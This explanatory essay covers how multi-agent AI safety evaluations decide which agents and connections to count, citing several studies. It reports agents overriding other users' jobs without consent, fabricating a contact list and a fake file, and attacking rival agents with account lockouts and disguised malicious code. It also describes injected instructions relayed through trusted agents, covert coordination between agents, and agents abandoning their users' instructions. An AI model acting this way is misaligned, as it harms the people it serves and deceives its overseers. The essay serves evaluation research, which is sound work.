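# Deciding Which AI Agents Count as Interacting in Multi-Agent Safety Evaluations

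## The two choices behind every multi-agent test

In a multi-agent safety evaluation, researchers run several AI agents in one environment and look for harm that the agents produce together. An agent here is an AI system that is given a goal and plans and takes actions towards it, usually through tools such as an email account or a command line. Most current agents are built on a large language model.

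*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes one such evaluation, in which researchers ran agents in a live laboratory environment for two weeks. They gave the agents the names of the lab's members and told them to email each one a greeting. After that the exercise was open-ended, and twenty AI researchers took part. The agents recorded their activity in their own memory logs and on a shared server on Discord, a group chat service. The researchers wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, and did not try to estimate how often they occur.

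Testing agents one at a time cannot reveal some multi-agent risks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and gave multi-agent risks their own category because some of these hazards are absent when each agent works alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, complained that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. This was a fair description of common practice but slightly too broad, since *PsySafe* (2024) had already proposed safety scores for groups of agents.

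### What the tests look for

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act in a way that achieves it. To illustrate this, the researchers ran a driving simulation with two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on the American convention of yielding to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each model was following its own convention, so testing either one alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

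In this scheme, conflict occurs among agents whose interests partly overlap and partly diverge. It covers any outcome in which some agent could have done better without another doing worse (in economists' terms, an outcome off the Pareto frontier). War and overfishing are both examples. In GovSim, a benchmark that Hammond and colleagues cite, language models manage a common resource such as a lake or a pasture, and even the most advanced models kept it from collapse in only 54% of cases.

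Collusion is cooperation between agents when the people affected need them to compete or check one another. The standard case is a market. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% in local markets with two sellers. Such software uses information about competitors, so sellers' programs can respond to each other without exchanging messages.

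Evaluators also look for cascades, in which one agent's failure spreads to others. Cascades do not depend on the agents' goals, because a false figure can pass down a chain of agents whether they are partners or rivals. Hammond and colleagues therefore discuss the spread of errors separately, under the effects of network structure.

### Participants and ties

Before reporting any of these failures, an evaluator has to decide which agents count as separate units, called participants, and which participants count as connected. A tie is a recorded connection between two participants under a stated definition, such as "has sent at least one message to". The participants and their ties form the interaction graph, usually drawn as dots joined by lines.

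*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, makes both choices in one definition. It requires a multi-agent system to have two or more separately addressable participants, where what one produces can affect the others through a message, shared state (stored information that one agent can change and another can later read), a joint decision such as a vote, or a task that one hands to another. Being separately addressable makes something a participant, and being able to affect another participant creates a tie. Because a possible effect is enough, the definition includes pairs that have never affected each other and perhaps never will. The review calls its participants "principals". Below, "principal" means the person or organisation an agent acts for, as it does in the work of Hammond and colleagues.

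Ties can have a direction. If B writes a file and C only reads it, information flows from B to C but not back, so the tie is directed. Two agents that exchange messages have a tie in each direction, which an evaluator may simplify to a single undirected tie. Six participants allow 15 undirected ties or 30 directed ones. Direction matters when tracing where a failure could spread, because an error that starts with C cannot reach B through a file that C only reads.

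Ties can also form chains, so A may have a path to C through B even if A and C have never dealt with each other. A connected group, which network researchers call a component, is a set of participants in which every member can be reached from every other by following ties, ignoring the ties' direction. Borgatti and Halgin (2011) point out in *On Network Theory* that a network can have more than one component. In a university class where nobody has made a friend yet, each student is a separate component of the friendship network. The number of components falls as friendships form.

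They also separate ties that are states, such as kinship, from ties that are events, such as emails, which a researcher can date and count. AI agents have both kinds. Permission to write to a shared folder is a state, and each write is an event. An evaluator who records only events will miss any channel (a route by which one agent's output can reach another) that no agent has used yet, while one who records only permissions will not know whether any output passed between agents.

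The number of ties an evaluator finds can depend heavily on what counts as a tie. Suppose ten agents can read a Discord server like the one in *Agents of Chaos*. If being able to read the server makes a tie, there are 45 ties, one for every pair. If only a reply makes a tie, there may be four or five. The evaluator must also choose whom to count as a participant. Two agents that each correspond with the same human researcher, but never with each other, look unconnected if only agents count. The researcher could still carry a false claim from one to the other.

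*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) notes that multi-agent sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing, automatically log interaction graphs and compute measures from them, such as how central each agent is. These graphs are useful, but whoever designed the logging has already decided what counts as a tie. If the software logs only messages, for example, the graph won't show that one agent left a file for another.

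### The boundary problem in sociology

Sociologists met this difficulty decades ago, when they began to map friendships, offices and business elites. Laumann, Marsden and colleagues (1983) named it in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis*. The problem is to state the rules that decide which actors and relations a study includes.

Kossinets (2008), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, gives examples of what can go wrong. A classic factory study followed 14 men in one room of an electrical plant. Researchers have reanalysed the data many times, but nobody knows how the men's dealings outside the room affected their behaviour in it. A later study mapped romantic relationships among pupils at a large high school, but well over half of the relationships they reported were with people outside the school. Conclusions about how relationships form inside the school therefore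 depend on the assumption that the outside ones had little effect.

Laumann and colleagues distinguished two ways of setting a network's boundary. The realist approach uses the boundary that the members themselves recognise. As Kossinets quotes them, the network counts as a social fact only because it is "consciously experienced as such by the actors composing it". A street gang is a reasonable example, since its members have views about who belongs. In the nominalist approach, the analyst chooses a boundary to suit a question, for example by taking the 500 largest firms in a country, whether or not those firms see themselves as a group.

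The realist approach transfers badly to AI agents. To apply it, an evaluator would have to ask each agent which others it is working with, or search its instructions and memory for mentions of them. But an agent can read a file without any indication that another agent wrote it, or use a service without a record of who else uses it. Agents can also conceal their coordination. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents that coordinate through messages that look benign to an observer, and such a pair's account of their own relationship would be unreliable. An agent's records of other agents may still be important evidence, particularly where someone alleges deliberate cooperation, but they are a poor basis for deciding which agents to count as participants.

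Sociologists disagree about how much freedom the remaining approach, the nominalist one, gives researchers. For Borgatti and Halgin, the researcher defines the network by choosing a set of nodes and a type of tie, and the choice of nodes is generally not an empirical question. They say networks have no natural edge, and they think much of the worry about boundaries comes from confusing networks with groups such as gangs, which have insiders and outsiders. In *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis*, a commentary on a 1989 version of the original chapter, Small, Perry and colleagues (2021) argue that network data are valid only to the extent that the boundary fits the social system or mechanism under study, and that it often does not fit.

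For safety testing, these positions differ less than they seem to. An evaluator is free to choose the question, but once the question is "could a planted instruction get from A to D?", the routes from A to D are a matter of fact, and a graph that omits one is wrong for that purpose. Laumann and colleagues, quoted by Kossinets, warn that researchers may omit key ties through oversight or because they used whatever data were convenient, and that such an error can make an entire analysis "meaningless". Relying on convenient data is tempting with AI agents, because message logs are easy to collect and records of who read which file often are not.

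### Six agents and four definitions

Suppose six agents run on the same day. A and B exchange messages. C has read a file that B wrote. C and D can both download code libraries from the same package server and upload to it, but neither has yet reached the other through it. E runs on the same model and prompt as A but has no channel to any other agent. F shares nothing with the rest. Only A and E share a model, and there are no other channels.

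The table adds one type of tie at a time, so that each row keeps the ties of the row above.

| What counts as a tie | Ties | Largest connected group | Agents on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages exchanged | A–B | A, B | C, D, E, F |
| Any channel used | A–B, B–C | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| Any channel available | A–B, B–C, C–D | A, B, C, D | E, F |
| Similarity as well | A–B, B–C, C–D, A–E | A, B, C, D, E | F |

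The agents are the same in every row. The group grows from a third of the population to five sixths of it because the evaluator has changed a definition. That change can also affect scores. The joint danger rate in *PsySafe* counts a round as jointly dangerous only if all the agents behave dangerously in it. Suppose the evaluator applies that score to the connected group, in a round where A and B behave dangerously and C does not. The round is jointly dangerous if only messages count as ties, but not if reading a file also counts, because C then joins the group. The wider definition therefore makes the agents look safer.

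D's place depends on a shared facility, not on any dealing between two agents. Kossinets studies a similar situation among people, linking individuals through the events and groups they attend. In his example, seven people belong to three overlapping groups. If the researcher forgets the middle group, the network can split in two, even though every person is still on the list. A package server is easy to forget in the same way because it looks like part of the infrastructure.

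E is the most doubtful case. Borgatti and Halgin say that similar traits and shared memberships are not strictly ties. Researchers use them as stand-ins because similar people tend to form ties and people with ties tend to grow similar. Neither reason applies to E, which has no way to form a tie with A and resembles A because they share a model and prompt, not because of contact. An evaluator may have good reasons to study A and E together, but a line between them on the graph means something different from the line between A and B.

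The choice of participants can matter as much as the choice of ties. Suppose another company operates B, and the evaluator decides to cover only in-house agents. When ties were defined as available channels, the six agents had three ties, an average of one per agent, since each tie counts for both agents it connects. Removing B leaves only the C–D tie, so the average over five agents is 0.4, and A can no longer reach anyone. In a small example from Kossinets, dropping one person from a network lowers the average by about 25%. Nowell, Velez and colleagues (2018) found the same sensitivity in public policy research. In *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains*, they describe findings as a direct reflection of who and what the researcher included.

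### Two errors

An evaluator who leaves out a tie between two agents can miss a failure they produce together. Suppose B writes half of a harmful program into the file, and C reads the file and supplies the other half. An evaluator who counts only messages as ties has no reason to read B's and C's output together, so each half passes inspection. This case is plausible, since Yang and colleagues cite work in which prompt fragments that are benign individually become harmful in combination.

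Wrongly adding a tie causes the opposite mistake of attributing to interaction what single agents do alone. Suppose A and E both delete their activity logs on the same afternoon. If similarity counts as a tie, they belong to one connected group, and the report may describe coordinated concealment, even though E would have deleted its log if no other agent existed. Yang and colleagues, who audited 44 evaluations and benchmarks, warn against taking a failure in a multi-agent setting as proof that the failure depends on interaction. They call an effect "inherited" if it stays much the same when the researcher removes the relation between the agents. Hammond and colleagues similarly exclude from their subject any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

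A looser definition of a tie makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. This trade-off matters most for D. The package server is part of the evidence that a failure could spread from A to D, even though no agent has used it to reach another. But if D fails on a day when nothing has passed through the server, that tie doesn't support the claim that the failure came from A.

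## What counts as one agent, and where the population ends

The example of agents A to F assumed six participants, but in a working system the number is often open to argument. For example, a travel service might have three customers. For each customer, the service starts an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a job and assigns the parts. Each orchestrator then starts two sub-agents, one to find flights and one to find hotels. All of these agents run on the same model, and every booking goes through the service's only account with a reservations site.

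| Unit | What the evaluator counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Distinct trained models | 1 |
| Running instance | Separate runs, each with its own context | 9 |
| Role | Orchestrator, flight finder, hotel finder | 3 |
| Account or name | Names in the reservations site's log | 1 |
| User served | Customers | 3 |

A context is the text a model can use at a given moment, including its instructions, messages and tool results.

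All five numbers are correct, but they lead to different reports. Suppose one hotel finder starts booking rooms that nobody wanted. An evaluator who counts by instance will report that one participant in nine has gone wrong. Counting by role or customer makes it one in three, and counting by model or account makes it the whole population.

Counting models is useful for finding out how widely a single flaw could reach, because all nine instances would have it. It is no use for studying what passes between an orchestrator and its hotel finder, because the two would count as one agent. An outside company can see accounts, so staff at the reservations site would find one customer who books a great many rooms, and they could not tell from their log that nine instances were at work. Counting accounts can also make the number of agents too high, since an agent with three email addresses looks like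 three correspondents.

Developers often describe their systems by role, but several agents can hold the same role. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which 3 to 20 agents with different abilities work together in an online game world. Its example team has ten agents but eight roles, because two are miners and two are lumberjacks. One instance can also play several roles in turn.

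Which user an agent serves matters most when users want incompatible things. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) covers single agents that serve several people, each with private information and possibly conflicting objectives, and notes that developers have implicitly optimised most existing systems for one person. If two of the travel customers want the last room in a hotel, the conflict is within one agent if it serves both customers, and between two agents if each customer has their own.

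### Separately addressable participants

Yang and colleagues' definition requires at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, which comes closest to counting running instances. They state that participants may share a model and that one participant may use several models internally, so the number of models does not determine the number of participants.

They also exclude some arrangements that involve many model calls, provided every step stays within one participant. In routing, a program picks which model will answer a query. In an ensemble, several models answer and a program combines the results. In repeated sampling, one model answers the same question many times and a program selects an answer, such as the most common one. In a planner-critic pipeline, one step drafts a plan and another looks for faults in it. These exclusions are sensible.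 For example, it would be odd to count 50 samples from one model as 50 participants when no sample can affect another.

The proviso is circular, however, because an evaluator must already know what one participant is to tell whether all the steps stay within one. The definition also leaves open who must be able to address a component. A workable reading, which goes slightly beyond the wording of Yang and colleagues, is that a component is separately addressable if something other than the fixed program around it can give it input. A critic that receives only the planner's drafts, in an order set by a script, does not qualify. It would qualify if the developers gave it a web browser, because anyone who publishes a web page may then be able to reach it without going through the planner.

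Shu and colleagues describe their agents as separate in that each acts without access to the others' internal states. That condition is easy to check, but it would be too weak as a rule for counting agents, because a planner and a critic with separate contexts would meet it even inside a closed pipeline.

### Sub-agents, copies and successors

The orchestrator and its sub-agents are a borderline case. Yang and colleagues include orchestrated teams when the members act as separate participants, which leaves the evaluator to decide whether they do. A sub-agent could arguably be treated as a tool. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, with a well-defined prompt and response. They have more trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own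 goals and no clear hierarchy. A hotel finder that receives one prompt, returns one list and then stops looks more like a tool than a separate participant.

Some attacks depend on the handover between agents, which an evaluator can miss by counting a sub-agent as part of its orchestrator. Yang and colleagues trace an attack in which outside content enters a system, trusted participants relay it, and it reaches a participant that can run code or send email. Each step can look valid, since the input was allowed and the final action was a proper response to its immediate sender. The evaluator has to follow the content from one participant to the next to see that an outside instruction has gained the authority of a trusted participant. If the whole team counts as one agent, the evaluator will still see that outside text caused a bad action, but not at which handover a check could have stopped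 it. A sub-agent should therefore count separately if it reads outside material or has its own privileges. Counting it separately adds little if it only reformats text that the orchestrator supplies.

Two copies of one model are two participants if each has its own context and can be reached separately. This holds even if they tend to make the same mistakes, because that tendency does not affect whether one copy can send the other a harmful instruction. It is a good reason not to treat their agreement as two independent opinions, and Yang and colleagues say that agreement alone does not establish independent support. Two copies with no channel between them are still separately addressable, but they do not make up a multi-agent system because neither can affect the other.

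The hardest case is an agent that hands its work to a successor. For example, a coding agent nears the limit of its context, writes notes on what it has done and what remains, and stops. A new instance reads the notes and carries on under the same account, in the same role and for the same user. The first instance can affect the second through its notes, but the second cannot affect the first, which has already stopped. On a strict reading of "affect one another", the pair is therefore not a multi-agent system.

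But the notes can carry a planted instruction from one instance to the next, and Yang and colleagues list memory and spawned agents (agents started by another agent) among the things that can preserve a compromise after its source has gone. The two instances should count separately in a test of whether a bad instruction survives, with a directed tie from the earlier to the later. They should count as one in a test that depends on how many agents are active at once, because otherwise a long job that uses 30 instances in turn would have 30 participants even though no more than one ever ran at a time.

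### One agent per user, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) came close to testing the effect of these choices directly in *Worse Together*. They gave the same users' requests either to a single agent, called a coordinator, or to a team with one agent for each user. The agents in a team ran on the same model in separate contexts, so counting models would give one in either case. Agents could message each other in peer-to-peer teams but not in silent teams.

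The experiments used four environments. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget of computing tokens too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers want their code changes merged before a deadline, but there isn't time to merge them all. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so booking one means moving a routine patient. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange group food orders and trips. The environments have 77 scenarios in total, and the experimenters normally ran each one 20 times under each arrangement. They tested up to five models per environment. All the environments except the programmers' merge queue make up a benchmark called MAMUBench, which has 74 scenarios.

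The table gives average results for two Claude models, with peer-to-peer teams in the "per user" columns.

| Environment and measure | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, per user | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: share of best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

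In the personal assistant environment, one user makes a request that affects the group, such as offering to pay more than an even share so that others pay less. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as peer-to-peer teams did.

Some of the behaviour that Paliskara and colleagues recorded can be identified only if the evaluator includes users in the population. In the token-budget environment, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. A coordinator that stops a minor job to free up tokens is setting priorities for everyone it serves, whereas an agent working only for Nadia that stops Viktor's job is overriding another agent's principal. Only the second is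 a candidate for a safety report, even though the command and the job may be identical in both cases and the group may even gain.

A team's size can also be misleading. As token-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. An evaluator who counted only agents with recorded actions would conclude that the sixteen-agent teams were the smallest. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the share fell from 82% to 25%, so the average number of active agents rose only from about 3.3 to 4.

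These results do not show that the number of agents caused the difference. A coordinator has every request in one context, whereas each team agent begins with only its own user's request, so the arrangements also differ in what each agent knows and whose interests it serves. The clinic partly separates these factors. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's peer-to-peer teams trailed its coordinator by 4 percentage points. When the facts arrived over several calls, the gap was almost 36 points, so scattered information seems to account for most of that model's gap. For Opus 5, the gap grew only from about 12 points to about 14, and in most of the scattered cases that its teams missed, the agent handling the patient already had all the facts.

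The loss is not inevitable either. Extra instructions to the clinic teams, mainly to book urgent patients the same day and not send them elsewhere, raised Opus 5's success to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of its coordinator. In the token-budget environment, adding a team lead with no user of its own helped at every team size. Adding a lead to a team for four users raises the number of running instances from four to five, but the team still serves four people.

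Caution is also warranted because the users are simulated, language models helped write every scenario, and the researchers did not compare the Claude model's judgements of consent with human ones. They also warn that a lead may not be available in systems that nobody designed as a whole.

### Fixed lists and missing counts

Almost all evaluations decide which agents belong to the population before the run begins. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, 42 of the 44 works keep the membership fixed, and the other two let agents spawn others to a limited degree, under a single administrator.

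Only 18 of the 44 works report an exact number of participants, while 38 report the communication topology, meaning which participants can contact which others. So at least 20 works describe how their agents connect without saying exactly how many there are. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since an evaluation can vary the number on purpose, as *AgentWorld* does. But if a work reports that a third of the agents failed, readers need to know the total number of agents.

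Even when the list of agents is fixed, some can drop out during a run. In the clinic environment, the test software retires an agent for the rest of a run after five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of the 120 runs of silent teams using GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model. In the runs with scattered information, 75 calls to retired agents went unanswered. Paliskara and colleagues report these retirements, so readers can distinguish patients whose agents made poor decisions from patients whose calls reached no working agent, which they couldn't do from the starting number of agents alone.

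### When the guarantee depends on a fraction

Counting errors matter most when a safety claim depends on the proportion of bad agents. The classical example comes from Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how a group can reach a reliable decision when some members behave arbitrarily, including by lying or telling different members different things. The classical guarantee requires *n* to be at least 3*f* + 1, where *n* is the number of members and *f* is the number of faulty ones, so fewer than a third may be faulty.

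If up to *f* of a group's *n* members are faulty and may never reply, the group must be able to decide after *n* − *f* replies. But the missing replies might belong to honest members who are slow, so up to *f* of the replies received could be from faulty members, leaving as few as *n* − 2*f* from honest ones. For the honest replies to outnumber the faulty ones, *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*. So *n* must be greater than 3*f*, which means fewer than a third of the members can be faulty.

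Seven agents can therefore tolerate two bad ones. The group can decide after five replies, of which at least three are honest. The guarantee no longer applies when three of the seven are bad, the case Yang and colleagues illustrate.

If each of the two bad agents starts one more bad agent, and the newcomers count as members, the group has four bad agents among nine. A group with four bad agents needs at least 13 members. Of five replies, as few as one might now come from an honest agent. The guarantee no longer holds, even though no honest agent was compromised, because the bad agents added bad members. To keep the guarantee, the original group would have needed 11 members, nine honest and two bad, which would make 13 after the spawning. More generally, if each of *f* bad agents adds *k* bad children, the original group must have at least 3*f* + 2*kf* + 1 members.

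The result depends heavily on which agents may spawn others. If all seven original agents start one child each, and each child behaves like its parent, there are four bad agents among 14 and the guarantee still holds. It also holds if children have no vote, because only the original seven agents, two of them bad, decide. An evaluator could reach much the same result by allowing one vote per account, but this works only if accounts are hard to obtain. Otherwise one operator can register dozens, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

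None of these rules is right for every system. A rule that protects a vote does not make the extra agents harmless, because children without votes may still send messages, use up a shared budget or persuade honest agents to change their minds. Yang and colleagues conclude that claims based on a fraction of malicious participants are incomplete unless they specify who counts and how spawned agents inherit trust. This seems right, and it applies to any test result of the form "safe with up to 30% bad agents", whether or not the group uses a Byzantine voting procedure.

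### One operator, several organisations or an open network

Besides counting the agents inside a system, an evaluator must decide where the system stops. The simplest boundary is a single operator, a company or laboratory that runs all the agents. The operator decides who may join, so membership is closed, but it can still grow if the agents spawn others. The operator can usually find out which instances its agents have started.

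When several organisations take part, none of them has a complete list of the instances involved. Paliskara and colleagues mention a Slack service that brings Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot, agents from three companies, into the same workplace chat channels. Each company may know how many instances run under its own agent's name, but the others see only the name. In practice, evaluators then tend to count accounts, which has the weaknesses already described. A joint evaluation could count instances instead if the organisations agreed to disclose how many they run, though they may have commercial reasons not to.

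In an open network, newcomers can join without anyone's approval, and there may be no complete list of members at any moment. Yang and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks largely start after participants have been admitted and trusted, so they do not test how a stranger joins, how trust changes during a run or how the operator removes a member's access. Yang and colleagues recommend tests with independently managed participants and changing membership, covering everything from discovery and admission through removal. An evaluator running such a test would need to report the membership rule and the number of members over time, because a single total would not describe the population.

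A serious drawback of drawing the boundary by organisation is that it can hide failures with a shared cause. Two banks that have never dealt with each other may run agents on the same model, with the same tools, on the same cloud provider's machines. A faulty update to one of those tools could reach both banks on the same day, and anyone testing the banks separately would treat it as two unrelated events. This is a good reason to test deployments together when they share a model, tools or infrastructure.

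The practical objection is that nobody can test everything linked in this way. Under that rule, every customer of a widely used model belongs to one population, along with every customer of any tool those customers use. No single company could assemble that population, because model developers, operators and cloud providers each control only part of the system and owe their clients confidentiality. Even small-scale tests take a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues' largest teams have 52 agents, and they estimate that running each of MAMUBench's 74 scenarios once with Opus 5 peer-to-peer teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

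The objection is a good reason not to demand a complete test, but it doesn't rule out demanding a selective one. An evaluator could build a copy of a shared tool, connect agents from a few organisations that use it differently, plant a fault in it and see which agents the fault reaches. This would show that a fault can spread from one organisation to another, and perhaps which safeguards stop it, but not how many of the tool's thousands of other users it would affect.

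Anything outside the boundary can still appear in the test as a source of input. Yang and colleagues distinguish an external adversary, who controls content or services outside the system, from an infrastructure adversary, who controls shared components such as a message router or a store of saved information. If the package server that C and D both use is outside the boundary, an attacker who takes it over is external, and the evaluator can imitate the attack by supplying a corrupted library. If the server is inside, the same attacker controls part of the system under test, and the evaluator must also consider what C could do to D by uploading to the server. The evaluator can leave the server out when testing whether D can resist a bad library, but not when testing whether C can harm D, because the server is the only route between them.

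## Connection by channel: messages, shared state and delegation

C and D are connected through the package server because D may download something that C uploaded. This suggests defining connection by channels, where a channel runs from one agent to another if the first agent's output can reach the second as input. Output includes actions, such as changing a file or stopping a program, as well as text. Input includes anything the agent receives, even an error message.

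Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call such a route a "link" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. A link might be a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both agents use. They regard the choice among these as an engineering detail, since in every case one agent's behaviour can depend on another's. The choice matters more to a safety evaluator, because different kinds of channel leave different evidence.

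### Four kinds of channel

Yang and colleagues identify six "interaction interfaces", the points in a run where information, decisions or authority cross a boundary. Message transfer, state propagation, authority transfer and collective commitment can connect one agent to another. The other two are admission, which concerns what enters the system from outside, and detection and intervention, which covers monitoring and blocking. A monitor that is itself an agent is also connected to other agents, because it can cut off their work.

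Direct messages are the easiest channel to record, since each has a sender, a recipient and a time. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Doug had learned, with some human help, to download research papers, and the researchers prompted it to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because the archive's website required proof that Mira was human, and Mira's machine had no browser. Mira reported this, Doug suggested another address, and the download worked. The agents influenced each other, since Doug's second suggestion depended on Mira's report.

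Reid and colleagues describe an example of contact through shared state from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. An agent that came across the file could be misled without receiving any message, but Reid and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say the belief spread without any message, since o3's request to Sonnet was one.

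Delegation passes on a task, often with authority to carry it out. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent without specifying a departure city or fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The request is also a message, but Yang and colleagues treat authority transfer separately because it is where information turns into a privileged action. An evaluator should record what the recipient can do, because a route to an agent that can spend money is more dangerous than a route to one that only writes summaries.

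A collective decision combines several agents' outputs into one result. Anthropic gave the agents in groups of four partly different facts about a choice, such as whom to hire, and had them discuss it and vote. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it only 17–36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

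Secret ballots are harder to classify. Suppose three agents vote on whether to end a run, and a program counts the votes. No agent sees another's ballot, but two votes to stop will also end the third agent's work, so each voter can affect the others through the count. If the program only reports the result to a human, no voter's output reaches another voter. On a strict reading, the voters have no tie in that case, although they made the decision together. Yang and colleagues would still include them, because their definition of a multi-agent system covers collective decisions. An evaluator can represent this by adding the vote to the graph and linking each voter to it, as Kossinets links people to the events they attend.

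### Connection through a shared environment

Agents can also affect each other without addressing each other or knowing the other exists. Reid and colleagues call the medium that agents share, such as a network, file system or marketplace, the substrate. They use "substrate coupling" to mean an indirect link through that medium, or through a chain in which one agent's output becomes another's input.

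One example is a team of agents that share a fixed daily allowance of requests to an outside service. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 requests and nine of them make 110 each. The tenth needs 50 but can make only ten before the allowance runs out. The other nine affected it through the shared allowance, without sending it any messages.

A chain of agents, each using the previous one's output, can become a loop. For example, one agent might summarise market news and a second might trade on the summary, moving the prices that the first agent summarises the next day. A mistake in the first summary can then come back to the first agent as apparent news. Public information can be enough to link agents. When Anthropic removed the direct channels between agents in a pricing game, the agents still matched one another's prices through a public listings board.

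The number of ties in a graph depends on how the evaluator draws a shared resource. If ten agents share an allowance, linking every pair of agents gives 45 undirected ties, while drawing the allowance as a separate node and linking each agent to it gives ten. The second graph is usually more useful because it shows which resource caused the trouble and where a limit on each agent would help.

### Agents of different organisations

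In the framework of Reid and colleagues, a link between agents still counts as a link when it crosses from one organisation to another, but the crossing changes who can control it. The framework has three tiers of governance. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules, as sellers on an online marketplace do. In open environments, no central authority governs the agents. The minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents determines the tier.

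On this view, the agents of two rival firms are connected if a channel runs between them, even if neither firm intended it. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can easily misjudge its tier. It may build a service agent for human customers and think of it as an internal system, but a customer who sends an AI agent to make an enquiry adds an agent that the company doesn't govern. They also use "organisation" to include a division or even a team, so the same problem can arise inside one business. They don't count a company and the vendor running its agent as two linked agents, because the two jointly deploy a single agent.

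The framework introduces substrate coupling as a risk of the federated tier. This could mislead evaluators, because both the shared allowance and the phantom mailing list involve agents under a single operator. Organisational boundaries mainly make evidence harder to gather. By default, each organisation's logs stop at its own boundary, so one firm may be able to show that its agent sent a request while only the other can show what happened next.

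### Declared, available and used channels

An evaluator can count the channels the design declares, those the agents could use, or those they actually used. Evaluators need to record these three sets separately.

| Channels counted | Record needed | What the evaluator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Architecture document | Routes that nobody planned, and planned routes that don't work |
| Available | Permission audit | Access through an unknown flaw, and channels that agents open after the audit |
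| Used | Execution log | Routes that no agent has used yet, and contact that the software doesn't log |

Architecture documents may show few connections between agents even when the agents can reach each other in many ways. Reid and colleagues consulted selected companies in mid-2026 and concluded that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose. But agents working for different employees can encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and code. A declared channel may also be unusable. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash had access to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could not publish an accusation there because its account was suspended.

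A permission audit must match one agent's right to write with another's right to read. It also goes out of date quickly if agents can install software or connect to new services. Reid and colleagues call this ability to gain channels during a run "dynamic substrate extension". They use "substrate escape" for cases where someone induces an agent to act outside the environment its operator governs. In a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, hidden instructions led an agent to create a new chat connection, and the agent then took messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. An audit from the previous day would not have listed that channel. Limiting agents to an approved list of services makes the audit more reliable but reduces what the agents can do.

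Execution logs should record reads as well as writes, and they should distinguish running instances that share a model or an account. Reid and colleagues also suggest tagging each piece of data with its origin and keeping the tag as the data moves between agents, which helps when several agents have rewritten the same text. A log entry may show only that a message arrived, and an agent's written reasoning is sometimes better evidence that it used the message. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reproduces the reasoning of an OpenAI agent as it applied exploits that other agents had suggested.

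### Three agents and one codebase

An Anthropic experiment makes the difference between these records easy to see. Anthropic put three instances of one Claude model on separate virtual machines (simulated computers) and had each convert the same backend, the server side of an application, from Python into another language. The backend was on a fourth machine. Anthropic gave each agent a different target language and didn't tell any of them about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

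Agents on every model soon began to assume the others were obstructing them deliberately. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled.

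Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. A truce could still follow the use of force or leave some users unsatisfied. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force and the agents later reversed the result. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between their versions, and in one of these, the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave way to the one working in Rust, abandoning their own users' instructions.

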